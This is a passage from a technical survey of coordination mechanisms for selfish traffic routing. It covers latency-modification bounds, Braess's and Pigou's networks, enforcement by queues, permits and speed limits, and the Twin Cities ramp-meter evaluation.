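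Σ ℓ̂_e(f_e)·f_e ≤ Σ h_e(f_e)·f*_e.

To prove the inequality, fix one origin–destination pair and let q be its quickest path when each link e has latency h_e(f_e). Because the modified latency never exceeds h_e and h_e is continuous, a user who switched to q would face a latency of at most h_e(f_e) on each link, up to a vanishing amount. Nobody gains by switching, so each user's current trip takes no longer than q under h. The flow f* sends the same number of users over paths no quicker than q under h. Summing over all users gives the inequality.

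With ℓ_e in place of h_e, this is the inequality behind the short proof of the 4/3 bound. For affine latencies, the right-hand side is Σ (βa_e·f_e·f*_e + b_e·f*_e). For any λ ≥ 1/β, the product f_e·f*_e is at most f_e²/(4λ) + λf*_e², which gives

Ĉ(f) ≤ (β/4λ) · Ĉ(f) + λβ · C(f*).

If β is at most √2, the best λ is 1/β, and the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is then at most 4/(4 − β²). If β is larger, the best λ is β/2, and the ratio is at most β².

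| β | Exact forecast, equilibrium f̄ | Any demand, any equilibrium | Any demand, potential minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2 |
| √2 | 1.09 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 1.5 | 1.07 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Raising β from 1 to √2 removes nearly three quarters of the possible loss when the forecast is exact, but increases the bound for wrong forecasts from 1.33 to 2. Raising β to 2 removes the remaining 9% loss but doubles the bound to 4.

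The last column gives a separate guarantee of 2β for an equilibrium that minimises the modified potential. The proof uses the same argument as the quick bound above. The area under a modified latency is at most the link's original total latency and at least 1/(2β) of its modified total latency. For affine latencies, this guarantee adds nothing, since the bound for all equilibria is lower for every β below 2 and equal at β = 2.

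A refinement improves the guarantee at high β. Let η be the largest ratio of threshold to actual flow among the links above their thresholds. The guarantee for a potential minimiser is then 2/(1 − (1 − 1/β)·η). With β = 2, this is close to 4 if some link is barely above its threshold, at most 2.67 if all such links carry at least twice their thresholds, and close to 2 if they all carry many times their thresholds.

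### The example network and Braess's network

The example network has latencies x and 1 + x/9. With a forecast of 1 and β = 2, the thresholds are the optimal flows, 0.55 and 0.45, so the equilibrium at demand 1 is optimal. Just above demand 1, both links pass their thresholds, and their latencies become 2 · 0.55 = 1.10 and 1 + 2 · 0.45/9 = 1.10. The total latency is then about 1.10, compared with an optimal total of 0.775, so the ratio is about 1.42.

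At higher demands, each trip takes (9 + βr)/10, compared with (9 + r)/10 without the mechanism.

| Demand r | No change | β = √2 | β = 2 | MinCharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.290 | 1.050 | 1 | 1 |
| just above 1 | 1.290 | 1.344 | 1.419 | 1.355 |
| 2 | 1.114 | 1.198 | 1.316 | 1.114 |
| 10 | 1.012 | 1.233 | 1.545 | 1.012 |
| 100 | 1.0002 | 1.380 | 1.918 | 1.0002 |

The ratio tends to β as demand grows, because h_e never returns to the original latency. MinCharge raises total latency only up to demand 1.5, whereas Potential raises it at every demand above the forecast. On parallel links, the ratio with β = 2 never exceeds 2, which matches MinCharge's guarantee. Above the forecast, traffic divides optimally and each trip takes as long as the marginal cost, which is at most twice the original latency. The bound of 4 allows higher ratios on networks where routes share links.

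Potential does better in Braess's network. With a forecast of 1 and β = 2, each of the two links with latency x keeps that latency up to a flow of 1/2 and has latency 2x above it. The shortcut and the constant links are unchanged. Up to demand 1/2, everyone takes the shortcut route, which is optimal. Between demand 1/2 and 1, users of the outer routes gain nothing by moving to the shortcut, because they would push an x link's flow past 1/2 and its latency would then be at least 1, the latency of the constant link they left. The flow on each x link therefore stays at 1/2, and the equilibrium is optimal at every demand up to the forecast, which a cap on the shortcut alone cannot achieve.

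Just above demand 1, the travel times on both x links jump and each trip takes 2 instead of 3/2. The ratio is 4/3, the same as without the mechanism. At demand 2 the ratio is 1.5, although the unmodified network would be optimal.

### Steeper latencies

For polynomials of degree d, β can range from 1 to d + 1. The latency h_e multiplies the coefficient of x^k by β or by k + 1, whichever is smaller. At β = d + 1 every coefficient therefore gets the factor k + 1, so h_e is again the marginal cost and f̄ is the optimal flow. The same two lemmas give these guarantees:

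- With an exact forecast, the equilibrium f̄ has a ratio of at most 1/(β · (1 − d/(d + 1) · (β/(d + 1))^{1/d})).
- At any demand, a potential minimiser has a ratio of at most β(d + 1).
- At any demand, every equilibrium has a ratio of at most 1/(1 − βd/(d + 1) · (β/(d + 1))^{1/d}) for β below (d + 1)^{1/(d+1)}, and at most β^{d+1} from there on.

The two formulas in the last item both equal d + 1 at β = (d + 1)^{1/(d+1)}. On parallel links, d + 1 is also the best worst-case ratio for a mechanism that is optimal at the forecast. Potential achieves this ratio on every network, but it is not optimal at the forecast.

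| Degree d | No change (β = 1) | β where the formulas meet | Exact forecast at that β | Every equilibrium at that β | Every equilibrium at β = d + 1 | Potential minimiser at β = d + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.09 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 1.44 | 1.29 | 3 | 27 | 9 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 1.41 | 1.51 | 4 | 256 | 16 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 1.38 | 1.72 | 5 | 3,125 | 25 |

For steep latencies, full confidence in the forecast is hard to justify. At degree 4, β = 5 gives an optimal equilibrium at the forecast, but the only guarantee for every equilibrium at other demands is a factor of 3,125, though the true worst case may be much lower. The separate guarantee for potential minimisers matters here because it grows only linearly in β.

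### A finite number of users

The mechanism also works with a finite number of players who each choose one route. The forecast then lists the expected players and the routes open to each. A link with n players has potential ℓ_e(1) + … + ℓ_e(n), and Φ is the sum of these potentials over all links. When one player switches routes, Φ changes by exactly the change in that player's latency. Players who switch one at a time, each to a better route, therefore always reach an equilibrium.

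An equilibrium need not have low total latency. Roughgarden describes a triangle of roads on which four players each choose between a direct road and a detour over two roads. The total latency is 4 if all go direct and 10 if all take the detour. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the ratio between them, 2.5, is the worst possible for affine latencies.

With affine latencies, Potential uses h_e(x) = βa_e·x + b_e − (β − 1)·a_e above the threshold. For β = 2, this is the increase in total latency when the x-th player joins the link.

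| β | Exact forecast, threshold equilibrium | Any demand, any equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.577 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.224 | 4.04 |
| 2 | 1 | 6.25 |

The middle column is the bound (√3 + 1)/(√3 + β − 1), which Christodoulou and colleagues proved in 2008 for players who tolerate a gap of β. For degree d, *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games* (2018) gives the corresponding bound (d + 1)/β for β ≥ 2(d + 1)/(d + 3).

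### Bad equilibria at an exact forecast

With an exact forecast, the bound of 4/((4 − β)β) applies only to the equilibrium f̄. The modified network may have other equilibria, and these can be worse than any equilibrium of the unmodified network.

Suppose roads A and B each have latency x, where x is the flow on the road, and a connector has a constant latency of 0.9. Group 1 can take A or B, and group 2 can take B or the connector followed by A. Both groups have demand 1, and the forecast is exact. Without a mechanism, group 1 takes A, group 2 takes B, and the total latency of 2 is optimal.

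With Potential at β = 2, the latency of A or B doubles when its flow exceeds 1. If the groups swap roads, group 2 takes the connector and A, and its users have a latency of 1.9. Moving to B would raise this to 2, because B would exceed its threshold. The swapped assignment is therefore an equilibrium, with a total latency of 2.9, 45% above the optimum. The groups could leave it only by swapping roads at the same time. The modified potential is 1.9 at this equilibrium and 1 at the optimum, so the equilibrium does not minimise it.

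Christodoulou and colleagues prove that no mechanism can both rule out all such equilibria and keep the worst ratio bounded. Their simplest instance has one player in place of each group, and the connector has a tiny latency ε. The swapped outcome has a total latency of 2 + ε, slightly above the optimum. It is an equilibrium even without a mechanism, since a player who switched alone would share a road and have a latency of 2.

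To make every equilibrium optimal, the designer must remove the suboptimal one. This requires raising the connector's latency above 1, because the optimum uses both A and B at a load of one player, so neither road can be slowed at that load. Suppose the two expected players stay at home and a third arrives whose only route is the connector. That player's trip takes more than 1 instead of ε, so the ratio is at least 1/ε, which grows without bound as ε approaches 0.

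With continuous traffic, the swapped outcome would not be an equilibrium on the unmodified roads, so the instance needs an additional group with demand 2 that can take A, B or a fourth road with constant latency 2. In the optimum, this group takes the fourth road, and the total latency is 6. Without a mechanism, its users move onto A and B until each road has latency 2, and the total is 8. To keep this group off A and B, the designer must raise their latencies above 2 for flows above 1. But these increases make the swapped outcome an equilibrium, and removing that equilibrium requires a connector latency above 1.

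The impossibility weakens quickly if the designer accepts equilibria slightly above the optimum. For finitely many players, if every equilibrium at an exact forecast must be within a factor α of the optimum, the worst ratio at other demands is at least (3 − 2α)/(2α − 2) for α up to about 1.21. The bound is 49 for α = 1.01, 4 for α = 1.1 and 1.5 for α = 1.2. From α ≈ 1.14 on, it is below the ratio of 2.5 that holds without any mechanism, so it no longer shows that the mechanism must do worse at other demands than having no mechanism.

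### Small forecast errors

A mechanism may guarantee only that at least one equilibrium is optimal at the forecast demand, as Potential does with β = 2. In general congestion games, where users choose sets of links that need not form a path, even this weaker guarantee leaves no protection against small forecast errors. Christodoulou and colleagues prove this using two groups of users, each with a forecast demand of 1/2.

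Links U and V have latency x, and links C and D have constant latency 1. Each user in group 1 needs U and either C or V. Each user in group 2 needs V and either D or U. In the optimum, group 1 uses U and C, group 2 uses V and D, and the total latency is 3/2. Without a mechanism, everyone uses U and V, and the total latency is 2.

For the optimum to be an equilibrium, the travel time on V must be at least 1 as soon as its flow exceeds 1/2, since otherwise users in group 1 would switch from C to V. The same holds for U because of group 2. If both demands are just above 1/2, then whatever users choose, U carries all of group 1 and V carries all of group 2. Both links therefore have flow above 1/2 and travel time at least 1, so every trip takes at least 2. Even the best equilibrium then has a ratio of at least about 4/3, the price of anarchy without a mechanism.

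The proof works because U and V are unavoidable. The designer needs a jump on them to deter users from the wrong combination, but the same jump also penalizes every additional user who makes the right choice. Two further instances show that where the designer can place the jump matters. Both resemble Braess's network with a forecast of 1 and give a lower bound of 7/6 for tiny errors.

In one instance, all users have the same options and can take a shortcut without a separate link by combining the two x links. To prevent this, the designer must raise the latency of the x links just above a flow of 1/2, and any additional traffic pushes at least one of them past that level.

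The other instance is a proper network in which the shortcut is a separate link, but a second group with demand 1 travels only over the shortcut. The shortcut's latency must stay 0 at a flow of 1, because the optimum sends that much flow over it. The designer can put the latency jump on the x links, on the shortcut just above a flow of 1, or partly on each. If both demands slightly exceed the forecast, the shortcut and at least one x link exceed their forecast flows, so users bear the added delay wherever the designer has put it.

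Networks with a single origin and destination are an exception. Christodoulou and colleagues extend ErrorTolerant, their mechanism for parallel links with an error margin η̄, to all such networks:

1. Compute the optimal flow at the forecast, and find the longest trip p* among the paths whose links all carry traffic.
2. Set each link's threshold at its optimal flow, and add η̄ to the thresholds of the links on p*.
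3. Raise the latency of every link above its threshold to at least W, where W is the latency of p* if it carries η̄ more traffic than at the forecast.

While demand exceeds the forecast by at most η̄, all the additional users can take p*. A user who switched to a path with a new link outside p* would push that link past its threshold and face a delay of at least W, which is no shorter than their present trip. Switching does not help if the new links all lie on p* either, because they take at least as long as the links they would replace. Otherwise, substituting the replaced links into p* would give a longer path. The flow is therefore an equilibrium without any added delay, and its cost rises continuously from the optimum. When demand falls short of the forecast, the thresholds act as caps, and the cost of the corresponding equilibrium also approaches the optimum as the error shrinks.

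In Braess's network with a forecast of 1, the optimal flow leaves the shortcut empty, so its threshold is 0 and the mechanism in effect closes it. With a margin of 0.5 and a demand of 1.5, the additional traffic all takes one outer route. The total latency is 2.75, compared with 2.625 at the optimum and 3 without a mechanism. The latency jump on the shortcut deters users from it, so the x links can take the additional traffic without a jump of their own.

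At low demand, however, closing the shortcut makes the ratio grow without bound. Potential avoids this because it never raises a link's latency by more than a factor β, but with β = 2 its total latency jumps as soon as demand exceeds the forecast. For general single-origin networks, Christodoulou and colleagues give no mechanism that is optimal at the forecast, tolerates small errors and has a bounded worst ratio.

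## Queues, permits and speed limits as means of enforcement

The designs so far assume that the designer can give a link any latency function that is at least as high as the original at every flow. Road operators have cruder tools, such as entrance signals, speed limits and passes. To work like a cap or a step, a tool has to deter any driver who would push the flow over the threshold, without adding delay while the flow is below it.

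Christodoulou and colleagues (2012) suggest a way to enforce each of their two designs on a road where traffic slows as flow increases. For the cap, they propose access control that lets in only as many vehicles per unit of time as the threshold allows. If more keep arriving, the queue at the entrance and the travel time grow without limit. For the step, they propose a speed limit that applies whenever flow exceeds the lower threshold, so that the trip takes as long as it normally would at the upper threshold.

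### A queue at the entrance

In Pigou's network at demand 1, the model's cap of 1/2 on the flow of link 1 gives half the drivers a trip time of 1/2 and the others a trip time of 1, for a total of 3/4. If a real signal enforces the cap, the first drivers find no queue and save half a unit of time by taking link 1. More than half of the traffic therefore heads there, and a queue forms. It grows until the wait reaches 1/2, when link 1 takes 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, as long as link 2. Everyone's trip then takes 1, so the total is 1, the same as without the signal. Half the traffic waits for half a unit of time, which uses up the entire gain of 1/4.

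This calculation is a worked example, not a published result, but the continuity lemma leads to the same conclusion. In the model, when the flow is at the threshold, drivers have the latency at the bottom of the jump. A queue gives them a latency between the bottom and the top, at the level that makes both links equally slow, as a steep but continuous rise in latency would. So on parallel links, metering by queue never lowers the total latency.

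It often raises it. In the example network, with latencies x and 1 + x/9, a signal that admits 0.5 to link 1 has these effects:

| Demand r | Ratio, no change | Ratio, cap without a queue | Ratio, cap with a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| just above 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.111 | 1.001 | 1.523 |
| 1 | 1.290 | 1.004 | 1.362 |
| 2 | 1.114 | 1.013 | 1.181 |
| 10 | 1.012 | 1.053 | 1.095 |

Just above demand 0.5, the queue doubles every trip from 0.5 to 1, although the road could easily take the extra traffic.

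Traffic models with fixed road capacities show the same effect. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov et al., 2026) surveys the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, including his "stable dynamics" model of traffic. When a link in that model reaches its capacity, a queue forms, and the waiting time becomes whatever delay the equilibrium requires. A toll equal to the waiting time removes the wait and leaves the flows unchanged. *Queue Replacement Approach to Dynamic User Equilibrium Assignment* (2025) similarly finds that, when drivers also choose when to leave, a toll matching the queueing delay at every bottleneck removes the queues without raising anyone's trip cost.

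In Pigou's network this toll would be worth half a unit of time and raise 1/4 in total. If that payment counts as a cost, the toll is no better than the queue.

Where routes share links, a queue can help. In Braess's network at demand 1, a queue that limits the shortcut to a flow of 0.3 shortens every trip from 2 to 1.65. Just above demand 0.3, however, it lengthens every trip from 0.6 to 1.3. Even with the best limit, the worst ratio of equilibrium to optimal total travel time over all demands is 1.309, the same as with the best continuous increase in the shortcut's latency. *Properties of Dynamic Traffic Equilibrium Involving Bottlenecks, Including a Paradox and Metering* (1993) describes a related case in a corridor with two groups of drivers. Widening an upstream bottleneck can raise travel costs because it worsens congestion downstream more than it relieves it upstream. Metering can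 then improve efficiency.

### Permits, lotteries and priority

To keep the gain on parallel links, the designer must ration places on link 1 by something other than waiting. If only permit holders may enter, and there are permits for a flow of 1/2, the total travel time in Pigou's network at demand 1 is 3/4, as under the cap in the model. The number of permits does not depend on demand, so the designer still does not need to forecast it.

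The way in which drivers obtain permits decides whether the gain survives:

- In a free lottery at demand 1, every driver has an even chance of a permit. The expected trip is 3/4, so on average everyone does better than without the cap.
- If permits go to whoever applies first, drivers will apply or set off earlier and earlier until the effort costs them as much as the permit saves. The queue has then only moved to another place.
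- If holders can sell their permits, the price settles at the value of half a unit of time. Payments between drivers cancel out, so the total cost is still 3/4, and the gain goes to those who received the permits.

Priority at the signal can enforce the cap in place of a barrier. If permit holders go first and fill the capacity, drivers without permits would wait indefinitely, so none of them join the queue. As the cap requires, the infinite latency deters these drivers without delaying anyone.

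Other schemes also separate drivers by something other than waiting. *CARMA* (2022) proposes managing a bottleneck with credits that drivers cannot trade, and compares this with a toll on a fast lane, under which a queue forms only on the slow lane. In *Selfish routing games with priority lanes* (2026), every road has a regular lane and a paid priority lane, and users choose between them. Priority either takes capacity from the regular lane or adds to its delay.

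With permits or priority, the operator must identify each vehicle and treat drivers differently. A local rule was supposed to need only a counter at the entrance, and in the model a cap applies the same latency function to every user of a link.

### A speed limit at its trigger point

A speed limit avoids the queue, but it is hard to apply because the equilibrium sits exactly at the flow that triggers it. In the example network, the best step holds link 1 at a flow of 0.705 because joining it would trigger the limit and raise the travel time from 0.705 to 1.95. But on a real road, one more car hardly changes the measured flow, and the limit comes on only after the detectors have registered the change.

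At demand 1, link 2 has a travel time of 1.03. While the speed limit is off, link 1 is quicker, so drivers move there and its flow rises above 0.705. The limit then comes on, link 1 becomes much slower than link 2, and drivers leave. Once the measured flow falls far enough, the limit goes off and the cycle starts again.

Fischer and Vöcking (2005), in *Adaptive Routing with Stale Information*, analysed this kind of instability for drivers who read latencies from a periodically updated bulletin board. If drivers always switch to the better route, traffic oscillates no matter how frequent the updates are. If they switch only with a probability that depends on how much time they would save, traffic converges to an equilibrium, as long as the updates are frequent enough. In another paper on old information, Fischer and Vöcking find that the difficulty of avoiding oscillation is determined by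 the age of the information and the steepness of the latency functions. A step is infinitely steep, which suggests that even slightly old information could cause oscillation.

Oscillation occurs even without a step. *Realizing Wardrop Equilibria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009) simulated a two-lane freeway with a stalled vehicle and a bypass. When congestion led drivers to choose routes by current travel times, traffic always oscillated with a period of about 1,000 seconds, and travel times on the two routes did not settle at equal values.

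Drivers who know only the average travel time on each link would not react to every change, but they would keep joining link 1 until its average matched the travel time on link 2. In the example network at demand 1, this happens when the limit is on about 26% of the time, assuming the flow on link 1 stays close to 0.705. Every trip then takes 1.03 on average, so the total is also 1.03, compared with 0.80 in the step model and 1 without intervention. These figures, like those for the queue, come from a worked example. Averaging turns the step into a steep but continuous rise, which cannot help on parallel links.

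Britain's Highways Agency has operated a flow-triggered speed limit on the M25, the motorway around London, since 1995. It was meant to smooth traffic rather than change routes, but it shows how hard the trigger is to operate. *Speed-Control and Incident-Detection on the M25 Controlled Motorway* (Rees, Harbord and colleagues, 2004) describes its first seven years. Signs showed a limit of 60 or 50 mph when flow passed set thresholds. The agency had planned to start at 1,000 vehicles per hour per lane, but raised this to 1,500 after research before the launch. Engineers adjusted the thresholds site by site, tuned the minimum time between changes, and used a moving average of the flow to keep the signs from switching too often.

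Drivers complained of a more basic problem, which was that the limit went up while they were stuck in a queue. Few vehicles pass a detector in a queue, so the system treated the jam as light traffic. In February 1997 the agency changed the rule to use speed as well as flow. The routing model does not have this problem because it treats latency as a function of flow, and low flow always means low latency, whereas on a motorway low flow can also mean a jam.

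The M25's limits are also much milder than a step would require. A cut from 70 to 50 mph increases travel time by 40%, while the step in the example network nearly triples it. If traffic at the threshold moved at 70 mph, the limit would have to be about 25 mph. Rees and colleagues report that drivers generally obeyed the M25's limits, but compliance later fell, possibly because enforcement had become less strict.

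### Different delays on the same link

Besides enforcing a cap, priority can bring selfish routing close to the optimum. Díaz, Giotis and colleagues (2014), in *Optimizing the Social Cost of Congestion Games by Imposing Variable Delays*, give users of the same link different delays and get arbitrarily close to the optimum at every demand, on any network with convex, differentiable latencies, such as affine ones.

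The mechanism divides the flow x on each link into N equal batches. Batch b has latency equal to the link's marginal cost at flow bx/N. On an affine link, this is 2a · (bx/N) plus the constant term, so later batches are slower. Anyone who switches to a link joins its last batch and faces the full marginal cost. Therefore, nobody wants to switch if and only if the flow is an equilibrium under marginal costs, and that flow is optimal.

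With one batch, the mechanism adds a delay equal to the marginal-cost toll and does not reduce total latency in Pigou's network at demand 1. As the number of batches N grows, the average latency on a link approaches the original latency ℓ(x), because the area under the marginal cost from 0 to x is x · ℓ(x). For an affine link with slope a, the excess total latency is a · x²/N, so the total over all links is at most 1 + 1/N times the optimum.

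| Batches N | Total latency in Pigou's network at demand 1 | Guarantee for affine latencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.792 | 1.167 |
| 10 | 0.775 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.7525 | 1.01 |

Six batches are enough to beat 1.191, the limit for ordinary mechanisms with non-decreasing latencies on two links. This is possible because Díaz and colleagues require only that the average latency on each link not fall below the original, whereas the usual rule applies to every user's latency. For example, with ten batches in Pigou's network at demand 1, the first batch on link 1 has a latency of 0.1, although the original latency at that flow is 0.5.

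A link can give some users shorter delays than others when they wait in a queue, because priority can change the order of service without changing the average wait. This does not work when the whole road is moving slowly, because no driver can go much faster than the surrounding traffic.

The mechanism must also keep a record of drivers' past routes. In Pigou's network, the average trip takes about 1/2 on link 1 and 1 on link 2. If newcomers to link 1 were last on the first day but got a random place from then on, drivers on link 2 would gain by switching. Díaz and colleagues therefore suggest rewards, such as parking or passes, that build up only while a driver keeps to the same route. They expect the scheme to be much easier to implement in computer networks, where routers and operating systems already handle priorities.

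Kosay, Saltan and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Traffic without Tolls*, apply a similar idea to intersections that schedule automated vehicles one by one. Each vehicle sends a request to a roadside unit, and vehicles that ask earlier generally cross earlier. A planner shifts the recorded request times forward or back according to each vehicle's route, to slow some routes and speed up others. In traffic simulations, the shifts acted like a fixed delay or time saving on each route.

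On the Sioux Falls road network, the method closed up to 71% of the gap between the equilibrium and the optimum. But the gap may be small. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues put it at about 0.5% of the optimum for the same network at the city's median traffic. The method also needs more information than a coordination mechanism is allowed to use, because the planner designs the shifts for a given demand and must know the vehicles' routes.

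### Ramp meters in the Twin Cities

The closest real counterpart to a cap enforced by a queue is the ramp meter, a signal that admits cars to a freeway a few at a time. Minnesota's transportation department had installed about 430 of them in Minneapolis and Saint Paul when the state legislature ordered a test of their effectiveness. Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001) presents the results.

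The consultants collected data with the meters on from 11 September to 15 October 2000. The department then switched off every meter until 8 December. After giving drivers a week to adjust, the consultants collected another five weeks of data. They measured traffic on four freeway corridors and several parallel main roads.

Without the meters, drivers avoided an average wait of 2.3 minutes at the ramps but spent 2.5 minutes longer on a freeway stretch of about nine miles. Cambridge Systematics estimates that metering saves 25,121 hours of travel time a year across the region, worth about $250,000, which is less than 1% of the estimated annual benefit of $40 million. Nearly all the benefit comes from more predictable trips and fewer crashes. Peak-period crashes, adjusted for the season, rose 26% without the meters.

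The time lost at the ramps thus offset most of the time saved on the freeway, largely as the queue argument suggests. But the meters did not work like a cap on a fast route. In the routing model, removing a cap increases the flow on that link, whereas turning off the meters reduced freeway traffic by 9% and peak throughput by 14%. Traffic on the parallel roads did not change significantly. The consultants think the missing traffic probably moved to earlier or later times and to local streets they did not observe.

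They attribute the loss of throughput to lower speeds and rougher merging, but do not estimate how much each contributed or how much of the effect came from rerouting. The figures contain no evidence that the meters saved time by shifting drivers to better routes. The gain seems to have come from letting the freeway carry more traffic.

Access Magazine explains how metering can reduce delay without changing anyone's route. In its example, people leave a stadium's bleachers and reserved seats through a shared passage. If stewards hold back some people from the bleachers, those from the reserved seats reach a nearby exit sooner, and more people get out per minute. If many of them are heading for a second exit that is too narrow, a queue can still build up and block the passage.

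The evidence comes from a single before-and-after comparison, since the department switched off all the meters at once and left no metered corridor to compare against. *Ramp Meters on Trial* (2002), an academic study of the same shutdown, found mixed results and called for a control method that accounts for delay at the ramps.

The department later switched the meters back on with modified settings. On the four test corridors, freeway speeds were 5 to 10% lower in 2001 than in 2000, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002). The comparison does not separate the effect of the new settings from the effects of other changes between the two years.

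Recent work on metering addresses the uneven delays it causes at different ramps. Riehl, Alami Badissi and colleagues (2026), in *C-EQ-ALINEA*, extend ALINEA, a widely used ramp controller, by letting neighbouring ramps exchange information. In a simulation of 24 hours of traffic on Amsterdam's A10 ring road, their controller spread delay much more evenly across ramps and drivers, and was at least as efficient as an established coordinated method. Because the ramps exchange information, the controller is not a local rule of the kind a coordination mechanism requires.
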